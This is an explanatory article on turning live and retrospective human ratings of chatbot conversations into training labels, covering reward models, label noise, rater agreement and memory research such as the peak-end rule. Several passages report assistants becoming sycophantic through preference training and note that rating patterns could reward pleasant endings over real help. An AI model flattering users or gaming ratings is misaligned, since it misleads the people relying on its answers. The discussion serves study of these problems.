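# Live and Retrospective Human Judgements of AI Conversations as Training Labels

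## How human judgements of conversations become training labels

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in a very large body of writing. In post-training, the company turns the model into an assistant, partly using human judgements. People indicate which answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. These judgements come from different people at different moments and often conflict.

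In a hypothetical conversation, a tenant whose boiler has been broken for two weeks asks an assistant whether she can stop paying rent. It replies warmly that she is within her rights, and she taps the thumbs-up, relieved. A few turns later, the assistant drafts a letter to the landlord and mentions that withholding rent can lead to eviction in some places. She ends the chat and gives it four stars out of five. The next day, a paid reviewer reads the transcript, notices that the assistant never asked where she lives, and scores the conversation 2 out of 7.

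The thumbs-up is a concurrent rating because it is given during the conversation. The other two are retrospective ratings because they are given after it ends. The stars are also a post-conversation rating because they are given immediately after the last turn. If the tenant judged the same advice a month later, knowing the landlord's answer, that would be a delayed rating. The tenant's judgements are first-party ratings, and the reader's is a third-party rating.

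| Judgement | When | Who | From what material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | During the conversation | The tenant | The exchange so far, and her own situation |
| Four stars | Just after the last turn | The tenant | Her memory of the whole exchange |
| 2 out of 7 | The next day | A paid reader | The transcript |

The tenant gave both the thumbs-up and the stars, but at different times and for different things. The thumbs-up rated one reply (a turn-level rating), while the stars rated the whole exchange (a conversation-level rating). Memory also affects the stars, since people tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end rule). The stars and the reader's score differ in person, time and material, so comparing them can't show whether the reader was stricter, knew less about the tenant's circumstances, or was simply judging a day later. Asking the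 tenant to reread the transcript the next day and score it on the reader's scale would come closer to isolating the effect of who is judging.

Researchers often call a rating "live" or "online" when the rater took part in the conversation, even if the rating came after the last turn. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared "online" and "offline" ratings of 1,920 chatbot dialogues, but the online raters filled in a questionnaire only after finishing a six-turn conversation. The study therefore compares participants' ratings with readers' ratings and doesn't measure how people would have rated the conversation midway.

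### From a judgement to a reward score

A thumbs-up rates a single reply, but the more common training label is a comparison. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, or two conversations, with a label marking which one the rater preferred. Scores can also supply pairs. For example, a reader who scores three candidate replies 6, 4 and 3 has ranked them, which gives three pairs.

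Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. This number replaces the human rater's judgement while the assistant is being trained, because training produces more responses than people could read.

The standard link between pairs and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

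P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each response a 0.50 probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 1.39 gives it 0.80. Training starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them so that the preferred response in each pair gets the higher one. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. At a gap of 1.39 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.22 if the rater chose A and 1.61 if the rater chose B. If 80 of 100 raters choose A, the total penalty is lowest at that gap. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

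The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a pair of bad answers yields as usable a label as a pair of good ones. The common reading of the formula also assumes a fixed preference behind the labels and treats disagreement as noise around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) question this assumption in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The same rater may choose differently when tired or distressed, and a reward model that is given the labels but not the rater's state then learns a mixture of the preferences from those states.

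Some developers use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It applies the same sigmoid to the probabilities that the assistant assigns to the two responses. Faulty labels still do harm, but they affect the assistant directly instead of through a reward model.

### Where people still do the labelling

AI systems now produce much of the feedback used in post-training, but developers still use human judgements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for ChatGPT as a loop in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. In April 2025, an update that OpenAI soon withdrew added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among its crowd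 workers' tasks. Anthropic also trains the model towards the values in a written constitution. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) says that human feedback still plays a central role alongside synthetic data that models generate from such documents, and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

Outsiders cannot tell how large the human share is. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on human comparisons and notes that they disclose little about the process.

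Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor reads an anonymised excerpt of a real conversation, writes down what the user was trying to accomplish, then critiques several versions of the reply and rates each from 1 to 7. The contractor also sees a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT. These are third-party ratings based on more than a transcript alone, but the contractor still has to infer an aim that the user already knew.

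But cost favours synthetic data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human preference label at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic example with an AI judge's label at one to two cents. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. The synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where they tried both, up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic-data result on general helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. However, an AI judge scored the results, and this may favour models trained on another AI judge's labels. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators 66% to 78% of the time, on 50 comparisons per task.

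Developers who use cheap AI labels also still depend on the quality of human ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in an AI judge as any departure from human preferences. An AI judge that faithfully copied a human failing would therefore count as unbiased.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A, and 20% of all labels then flip at random. A keeps four fifths of its own labels and gains one fifth of B's:

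0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

The preference looks weaker, and the gap a reward model would learn shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A is still preferred. Any flip rate below one half preserves the order, because random flips move every preference towards 0.50 but not past it.

Sabotage also weakens the observed preference without reversing it, if the saboteurs are few. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes, from a 404 Media report, a contractor who admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. If the true preference for A were 0.8, the observed preference would fall to 0.68 if either 40% of all labels were random or 20% were deliberately inverted.

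Errors can also all favour one answer. In this example, answer A is correct and somewhat unwelcome, answer B is flattering, and 80% of raters would choose A on reflection. If 40% of those raters pick B instead and nobody errs the other way, A's share falls to 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, and B wins. This bias makes 32% of the labels wrong. If the same percentage of errors were scattered at random, A would still lead with 0.61.

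More data helps when labelling errors are random but makes matters worse when they are biased. If biased labels favour A at a rate of 0.48, a sample of 100 will show A ahead nearly a third of the time by luck. A sample of 10,000 will practically never do so, and the developer gets a precise estimate of the wrong order. When the answers are close, even a weak bias can reverse the order. More than 37.5% of A's supporters must switch to reverse it when the true preference for A is 0.80, but only a little over 9% when it is 0.55. Close pairs probably also attract the most errors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) built this assumption into its simulated raters, based on psychological work on comparison.

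Experiments with artificial noise support the part of this arithmetic that shows noise can be harmless. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers drew 300,000 labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless label. The scaling trend they had found with clean labels persisted, though they suspect that noisy labels require larger samples before it shows clearly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with a quarter of the labels corrupted at random scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test for such models, which was still competitive with clean training. Models trained on wholly random labels scored 0.532, about what guessing would achieve.

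The same work also introduced systematic calibration errors and found hardly any change, so an error can be systematic and still do little harm. This is probably because a rater who misuses the scale does so for both answers, and much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A preference for flattery doesn't cancel in this way because it affects the score of only one answer.

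Later training can then enlarge the fault. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the step in which an assistant learns to earn high reward while staying close to its starting behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × reward gap), where β sets how strongly training favours reward. Labels that split 52 to 48 in favour of flattery produce a reward gap of only 0.08. If the starting model gave the flattering and correct answers equally often, then at β = 10 it would end up flattering 69% of the time. In the paper's computational experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration considered.

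### Measuring agreement

Researchers rarely know the true preference, so they check whether raters agree with one another. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. If two raters each approve a random 90% of conversations, they will agree on 82% of them on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that would arise if each rater handed out labels at their usual rates regardless of the item, and divides by the most that could have remained:

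kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, who can be different people for each item. It computes the chance level from all the raters' labels pooled.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with missing ratings and any number of raters, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations rather than from differences between raters or leftover noise. In some versions, differences in rater severity (a steady tendency to score higher or lower than others) lower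 the result, while other versions ignore them. The average of several raters' scores has a higher intraclass correlation than a single rater's score, which matters when deciding how many raters a study needs.

Raters can look close and still share almost no information. Suppose two readers each score the same 100 conversations from 1 to 5, and neither uses 1 or 2:

| | Reader B gives 3 | Reader B gives 4 | Reader B gives 5 | Total |
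|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A gives 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Reader A gives 4 | 7 | 50 | 13 | 70 |
| Reader A gives 5 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 20 |

The two readers are within one point of each other on 96 conversations and agree exactly on 56. But chance alone would produce an exact agreement rate of 0.10² + 0.70² + 0.20² = 0.54, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.04. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances and a basic intraclass correlation, which give credit for near misses, are also about 0.04. Both readers give 4s most of the time, and when one gives a different score, it barely helps predict the other's score.

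Careful readers could also produce a result like this if the 100 conversations were about equally good, because there would be few differences in quality for them to agree on.

Published figures show the same effect of lopsided labels. Banerjee and colleagues report that two human annotators agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons, with a kappa of 0.58, while two AI judges agreed on 84% but had a lower kappa of 0.44. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was roughly 52% for the humans and 71% for the AI judges, so the AI judges must have given one of the two verdicts much more often than the other. On summarisation, the two humans agreed 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, Krippendorff's alpha among transcript readers ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality.

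### Reliability and validity

All these statistics measure reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. High reliability does not guarantee validity, which is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If three readers all make this mistake with the tenant's first reply, they will agree perfectly on a bad label. The same problem applies to AI judges. The one that labelled Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data voted 32 times on each pair and agreed with its own majority 91.9% of the time, but the researchers point out that such consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences.

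The rater's instructions also limit what a score is valid for. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that the Project Lily reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy. Their scores might measure tone very well but still be a poor guide to whether the tenant can lawfully withhold her rent.

Agreement checks are weakest against faults that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that people working under the same strain may drift in the same direction, and that filtering out dissenters would then leave the drift in place. They offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data of their own yet. Filtering would also miss shared drift from other causes, such as a common training manual or a common taste for confident prose.

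Labels can be useful even when agreement between raters is low. If one tenant wants a quick answer and another wants a careful one, they may rate the same transcript differently and both report their satisfaction accurately. Researchers cannot compare a first-party rating with other first-party ratings of the same conversation, because only one person had it. They can ask that tenant again later, but if she changes her four stars to two, the change may be noise, a fading memory, or a better-informed opinion after the landlord has written back. Readers' labels are easier to check because any number of readers can score the same transcript. A developer who selects data by agreement between raters will tend to favour readers' labels over hers simply because they can be checked this way.

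## Memory experiments on remembered and momentary experience

To give a four-star rating, the tenant has to remember the conversation and then turn that memory into one score. Psychologists have studied both steps since the early 1990s by asking people to rate an experience while it lasts and again once it is over. In most of these experiments, the same person gives both ratings, but the ratings differ in material as well as timing, because a live rating covers one moment and the later rating covers a memory of the whole experience. Most of the evidence concerns pain or mood, and very little concerns conversation.

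### Cold water and colonoscopies

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand stayed in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand stayed in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree. Most students still found the warmer water unpleasant. The students reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. The long-trial average then fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds.

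The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Like a rater labelling a preference pair, each student had compared two whole episodes, and most preferred the one that contained all the discomfort of the other plus more. Seventeen of them correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but judgements of length correlated only weakly with the students' choices (0.16).

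The researchers explained the choice by a version of the peak-end rule, in which people judge an experience by the average of its worst and last moments. The two trials had equally bad worst moments, but the long one ended better. The rule also accounts for the near-even split among students who felt little or no relief from the warmer water. Six of them chose the short trial and five the long one, and their worst and last moments were about the same in both. Among students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 of 21 chose the long trial.

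The second finding, duration neglect, is that the length of an experience has little effect on how people rate it afterwards. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation, each in a short version and a version three times as long. Overall ratings followed the peak and the end, and length had no separate effect. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found much the same in colonoscopy patients, who reported their pain every minute during procedures that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Their remembered pain correlated with the worst moment and with the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as especially bad.

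Live ratings could have produced these results by drawing attention to particular moments, so Kahneman and colleagues repeated the cold-water experiment without the ratings. Of the 37 participants, 24 still chose the long trial.

The same pattern appears when someone else judges the experience. In the colonoscopy study, the doctor and nurse rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings, and their judgements followed the worst and last moments. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read lists of discomfort ratings that a stranger had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort. A simple combination of peak and end accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgements, and adding duration explained a further 3%.

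Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, point out that memory played no part in that experiment, since the readers were evaluating a list. They attribute the duration neglect to readers focusing on the peak and end numbers, and found that the neglect disappeared when graphs replaced the numbers. A reader with a complete transcript may therefore also give too much weight to a few striking turns, so having a reader judge the conversation instead of the user doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

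### Peak and end, or simply the average?

These results are strong evidence that people don't add up their discomfort, but they are less informative about whether people average it. The series 2, 5, 8 adds up to 15 and the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to 19, so a person who summed would call the second worse. But the averages are 5 and 4.75, so a person who averaged would call the second slightly better. The distinction matters for training labels because a developer would probably be content with a conversation rating that reflected the average quality of the turns.

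The largest of the founding experiments gives some support to the average. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in place for up to three minutes before removing it. Final pain averaged 1.7 on a ten-point scale in the modified group, compared with 2.5 in the other. Patients in the modified group later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 in the other group, and only 8% of them ranked the procedure as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, compared with 14% of the others. The modification lengthened the procedure by only about a minute on average, so the trial mainly tests gentler endings, and it shows that they improve patients' memory of the procedure.

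However, the ratings patients gave afterwards correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their peak (0.44) or final pain (0.33), and only weakly with duration (0.10). These correlations treat peak and final pain separately, while the peak-end rule combines them, but they show that patients' memories also reflected the rest of the procedure.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 results from the literature. The peak-end combination correlated at 0.58 with retrospective ratings (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which corresponds to about a third of the variation. Duration had essentially no effect. But the overall average predicted the ratings about as well. The two predictors are hard to separate in many experiences, because an episode with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too.

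### A worked example with turn ratings

The two rules give different results for some conversations. Suppose a user rates each of five turns from 1 to 5. Conversation A goes well until the last turn and scores 4, 4, 4, 4, 1. Conversation B starts badly and recovers, scoring 1, 4, 4, 4, 4. Both average 3.4. If her remembered rating is the average of her ratings for the worst and last turns, A gets (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 and B gets (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, so she prefers B.

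The worst-plus-last formula comes from *Which Moments Matter?* (Bosch, Ihme and Bohmann, 2026), a study of 2,576 public transport trips in three German cities. Passengers answered a short questionnaire on their phones every five minutes and an almost identical one about the whole trip at the end. The researchers compared several ways of predicting the final rating from the earlier ones. The last column below gives the AIC of each prediction, a measure of statistical fit where lower is better.

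| What the user remembers | Conversation A | Conversation B | AIC for the transport trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3,768 |
| Most extreme and last (classic peak-end) | 1 | 2.5 | 3,920 |
| Worst and last | 1 | 2.5 | 3,330 |
| Last only | 1 | 4 | 3,509 |
| Worst only | 1 | 1 | 3,858 |

The classic rule did worse than the plain average here. For each trip, it used the rating furthest from that trip's average, which could come from an unusually good moment. The better formula always used the worst rating. In conversations A and B, the most extreme turn is also the worst, so the two formulas give the same result.

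Passengers in the study answered nearly the same questions twice within a few minutes, so some may have repeated their last answer. Bosch and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the second-to-last rating instead of the last one, but they could not rule out the problem entirely. It would also arise in an app where users are asked to give the last reply a thumbs-up and then rate the whole conversation with stars.

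People probably combine these rules when they remember an experience. *Mental effort and discomfort* used a demanding mental task, which is closer to a working session than cold water is, and found that the average, peak and end each explained part of the remembered effort that the others did not. Even a combination can reverse a preference. If the first four turns of A had scored 5 instead of 4, A would average 4.2 and be clearly better than B on that measure. B would still be remembered as better if the worst and last turns made up more than about 35% of the remembered score and the average made up the rest.

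The formula would also reward a pleasant ending. If the assistant in conversation A added a polite closing turn that the user rated 4, the average would rise only from 3.4 to 3.5, but the worst-plus-last score would rise from 1 to 2.5. Training on such ratings could teach an assistant to end conversations pleasantly without making it more helpful.

However, preferring B may be reasonable. Unlike the last seconds of a cold-water trial, the last turn of a conversation often determines whether the user got what she came for. If A ended with a letter that the tenant couldn't use and B ended with a good one, she would be right to prefer B. To show that memory had distorted the choice, researchers would need to compare two conversations with the same outcome but a different order of good and bad turns.

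### Where the peak-end rule fails

The peak-end rule seems to work best for short, intense experiences of one kind, such as pain. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes with both happy and violent scenes. Averages over the whole film predicted their overall ratings better than peaks and ends did. But the sample was small, and the students rated the scenes after watching the film and retelling its story, so even the scene ratings came from memory.

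Studies of everyday experience give more support to the average. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the way a day ended had little effect on people's ratings of the whole day, and in which the average across 24-hour periods best predicted how happy people remembered being on holiday. A study of meals found that duration, peak and end all had little effect on how people remembered them. People can also take duration into account when something, such as waiting, makes it noticeable.

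Most chatbot conversations are milder than a colonoscopy and more varied than holding a hand in cold water, so they look more like the cases in which the average of momentary ratings predicts the retrospective rating well. But a chat can also include a distinct failure, such as a lost document or an insulting refusal, and then the worst moment may have the most influence on the retrospective rating. None of the studies compared here used chatbot conversations, so their results suggest patterns to look for in users' ratings but can't be used to set the weights for different moments in a chat.

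### Reported feelings and remembered feelings

Researchers call the difference between people's live ratings and their later ratings the memory-experience gap. *Comparing Continuous and Retrospective Emotion Ratings in Remote VR Study* (2024) examined how pleasant people rated virtual-reality videos while watching them and afterwards. The average ratings differed significantly for three of the four kinds of video, and the later ratings varied more. The live and later ratings used different scales, but the researchers doubted that this alone explained the result, because ratings of how arousing the videos were did not show the same pattern. *Mind the Gap!* also reports a memory-experience gap in the emotions of people evaluating the user experience of software.

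Averaging can produce part of such a gap. A person who rates successive moments 2, 8, 3 and 9 has an average of 5.5, even if she never felt lukewarm. If she then rates the whole experience a 9, she may remember it well and be summarizing it differently. So a developer who finds that users' star ratings differ from the average of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot conclude that the users have forgotten anything.

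Memory does fade, however, and Robinson and Clore argued in 2002 that people who lack details of an episode answer from their general beliefs. *Reconstructing Experiences through Sketching* (2009) draws on this account. For example, a woman who remembers a particular quarrel during a week with her family can work out how angry she was, but if she remembers only that she was there, she may answer from her belief about how family visits usually go. *Beyond Experience Sampling* (2012) quotes the starting point of one such theory, that emotional experience "can neither be stored nor retrieved". On this view, people always reconstruct past feelings, and the quality of the reconstruction depends on what information they still have.

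The limited evidence on delay fits this account. Strijbosch and colleagues found only one earlier study that had tested the peak-end rule at several delays. In that study, the peak and end of a holiday predicted ratings of it the next day and three weeks later, but not seven weeks later. Colonoscopy patients still showed the peak-end pattern after a month.

A month after her chat, the tenant might therefore rate it based on her general opinion of the assistant. Her rating would then be a poor measure of this particular conversation, but it might look very reliable because she would give nearly the same answer each time. Showing her the transcript could help by bringing back details. Cued recall, in which people review a recording of an experience while they describe it, is based on the same reasoning.

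### Memory for conversation and for who wrote what

Stafford and Daly (1984) found that people remember only a small part of what others say to them. In *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025), participants listed up to ten moments they remembered immediately after a group conversation, then found each one in the recording. The 419 moments lasted 110 seconds on average and ranged from one second to almost ten minutes. Because participants could list at most ten moments, these figures don't measure how much they had forgotten. They do suggest that people often remember a stretch of talk rather than a sentence, so people rating a conversation later could easily overlook a wrong sentence in the middle of a pleasant stretch.

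Conversations with an AI system add another difficulty, because the user and the assistant often produce something together. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people remember which part was theirs. 184 participants came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and later wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for the ideas, for the sentences, for both or for neither. About a week later, they saw their 40 items mixed with 20 new ones and said where each idea and sentence had come from.

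Participants identified sources most accurately for items they had produced entirely alone. Compared with those items, the odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95% lower when the idea came from the chatbot and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the participant had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence. For example, someone who was right about 95% of her unaided ideas would be right about roughly 49% in the first case and 73% in the second. Using the chatbot for both steps reduced accuracy less than these separate effects would suggest, presumably because there was only one source to remember. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy.

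Zindulka and colleagues' explanation is that people rarely store a record of where a thought came from. They infer the source from traces such as the effort of producing the thought, and a fluent suggestion that they rework leaves traces much like those of their own ideas. The researchers also mention a small study in which people who wrote essays with a language model recalled less of their own text than people who worked unaided or with a search engine.

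This is direct evidence about chatbots, but it concerns authorship, not ratings. Misremembering who wrote what would affect a delayed rating if the user had to judge the assistant's contribution. A tenant who had rewritten the assistant's weak letter might later credit the assistant with her own improvements, or blame it for a threat she had added. She is less likely to make this mistake right after the chat, when she can scroll up and check.

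### Knowing how things turned out

A delayed rating can also reflect events that happened after the conversation. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with accounts of historical events. People who had read how an episode ended considered that ending more likely than people who hadn't read it did, even when he asked them to ignore it.

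If the landlord starts eviction proceedings, the tenant may feel that the assistant should have predicted this, but if he repairs the boiler instead, the same careless advice may seem shrewd. The outcome is still informative because it shows whether the advice worked in her case, and some researchers deliberately collect hindsight labels for training. The bias is a serious problem if she is asked whether the assistant answered sensibly given what it knew, but a much smaller one if she is asked whether she ended up better off. Fischhoff's experiment did not involve advice or a chatbot, so it does not show how large the effect would be on such ratings.

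### The case for asking afterwards

Despite these errors, retrospective ratings may predict what users will do next better than live ratings do. People choose based on what they remember, as the students did when they chose to spend longer in cold water. In the colonoscopy trial, 64% of the patients who ranked the procedure as the least unpleasant of the listed experiences later returned for another, compared with 45% of those who ranked it as the worst.

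Improving the memory had a less certain effect on behaviour. Over about five years, 53% of patients with the gentler ending returned, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings. The adjusted odds of returning were 41% higher (confidence interval 2% to 96%). So remembered experience is related to later choices, but the trial gives only weak evidence that a better ending changes them.

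A rating can also come too early. Dudzik and Broekens (2023) argue this in *A Valid Self-Report is Never Late, Nor is it Early*, drawing on theories in which emotions arise from a series of evaluations. A person notices quickly that something unexpected has happened, but may need longer to work out what it means for her goals or whether it offends her values. If someone asks how she feels before she has finished, her answer describes an incomplete reaction. The request can also interrupt what she is doing. After some time, forgetting outweighs the benefit of further reflection, so the best time to ask is somewhere between immediately and much later.

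Dudzik and Broekens present no experiment and say nobody knows how quickly either process runs. They expect reactions to simple events to settle quickly, and suggest collecting both an immediate and a later report for complicated ones. Their argument is about feelings, but it extends to advice. The tenant's thumbs-up recorded her relief at being told what she hoped to hear, and a few minutes of thought might have led her to wonder whether the answer applied where she lives. It might equally have changed nothing, since reflection can't supply legal knowledge she doesn't have.

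They also recommend that researchers record the time between an event and the report about it. Li and colleagues note that field studies of patients seldom do this, though their own survey did, with a median delay of about four minutes. A chatbot developer can log the interval automatically. Without it, the developer can't separate ratings of a conversation the user still recalls in detail from ratings that mostly express her opinion of the product.

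## Users who rate the same session during and after it

The most direct way to find out how time changes a judgement is to have one person judge the same session twice. The tenant would rate each reply as it arrived, then rate the replies again an hour or a week later. The later rating would still depend on a memory, a recording or a transcript. Most such studies come from user experience research, and they more often measure how people felt while using software than how good they thought an answer was.

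### Large and small gaps between ratings

*Mind the Gap!*, by Bruun and Ahm, compared "concurrent" and "retrospective" emotion ratings of two versions of a program, one that worked normally and one with deliberate usability problems. As Fuglsang, Haxholm and Hubert (2016) describe the study in *User Experience Using Physiological Measurements*, a sensor recorded participants' skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. As soon as they finished, participants rated their overall emotional state on the Self-Assessment Manikin (SAM), a scale that uses simple drawings of a person instead of words. One row of drawings runs from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to excited, often with nine steps each. Participants then watched clips of their own session, taken from peaks in the skin recording, and gave a SAM rating for each event they remembered correctly.

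With the faulty version, the overall ratings were significantly higher than the average of the clip ratings, and Bruun and Ahm call them overestimates. With the working version, the overall ratings did not differ significantly from the clip average, although they correlated with the highest and last peaks of arousal.

Participants gave both sets of ratings after the session, so both are retrospective. Treating the clip ratings as live ones assumes that watching a recording brings back the original feelings. The choice of clips also affects the comparison. If most of the peaks in the faulty version came from the planted problems, the clip average describes the most troubled parts of the session and leaves out the quiet ones. An overall rating could then differ from the clip average even if participants remembered the session accurately.

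In a master's thesis at the University of Jyväskylä, *Are memories consistent with experience?*, Noponen (2019) had participants carry out several tasks on a Finnish website and rate their experience along the way, immediately afterwards and a week later. The later ratings were mostly consistent with the live ones. But they also correlated strongly with the peak and the end of the session, and this effect weakened with time.

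Both findings can be true if nothing dramatic happens in the session. A user who gives ratings of 5, 6, 5, 6 and 6 has an average of 5.6, and her worst and last ratings average 5.5, so almost any way of remembering the session gives about the same score. The two studies suggest that live and later ratings diverge mainly when something goes wrong. Fuglsang and colleagues cite earlier work by Baumeister and colleagues that also found a larger gap for negative experiences. If this holds for chatbots, the timing of a rating matters most for failed conversations, which are the ones developers most want to identify.

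*Validity of Three Discount Methods for Measuring Perceived Usability* (Boyd et al., 2019) reports usability ratings collected in a laboratory, then again one and two weeks later. The average ratings did not differ significantly, but averages can hide large changes in individual ratings. If one user moves from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the average stays at 3. Only 18 of the original 33 ratings had a follow-up rating after two weeks, and the users saw the same scale each time, so some may have repeated an answer they remembered.

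*Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations* (Uno, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found no peak-end pattern in recorded conversations between two people, but it did not have live ratings from the participants. After each conversation, both participants had answered questions about how they depended on each other, for example whether their interests conflicted. In place of live ratings, Uno had a language model estimate matching ratings from each utterance. Uno found no relationship between these estimates and the participants' later answers, using either a peak-end formula or a neural network that took account of the order of the utterances.

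The rater therefore changed along with the time of rating, from a model reading the words to a person who had been in the conversation. Uno suggests that inaccurate estimates may largely explain the result. It also doesn't support the idea that people remember the average, since both methods predicted the later answers better than the average of the estimates did.

### Cued recall

Cued recall is meant to collect moment-by-moment ratings without interrupting the participant. The researcher records the session, usually as a video of the screen with sound. Afterwards, the participant watches the recording, in full or in selected clips, and at each point of interest describes what was happening and rates how it felt at the time. If the researcher also wants an overall rating from memory, the participant has to give it before the replay, as in Bruun and Ahm's study, because watching the recording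 could change it.

When sessions are long, it matters which clips are chosen. Bruun and Ahm could choose clips by skin response, but a chatbot developer has no skin sensor and would have to rely on something visible in the log, such as a user repeating her question.

People recall more with a replay than from memory alone. Fuglsang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people solved problems with circuit boards. Thinking aloud during the task captured the most of their actions and considerations, followed by cued recall and then free recall. Russell and Oren showed eight people screenshots of their earlier web searches and asked what they had done next. The participants could still answer days later, but they needed more screenshots as the delay grew.

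People's memory of how they felt is harder to verify than their memory of what they did. In *Asserting Real-Time Emotions through Cued-Recall* (2016), Bruun and colleagues used skin conductance and SAM ratings to compare 38 participants' emotions during the original session and during the replay. They found significant correlations between the two and concluded that cued recall was valid for evaluating user experience.

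In *Do You Feel the Same?*, Bruun, Law and colleagues (2021) later tested whether the method still worked after a delay. Across two studies, 100 participants used an email program with planted faults, then watched their own recordings immediately or up to 24 hours later. Some also saw emotional pictures in between. Skin conductance and heart rate during the replay correlated significantly with the original signals, and the researchers judged the method robust.

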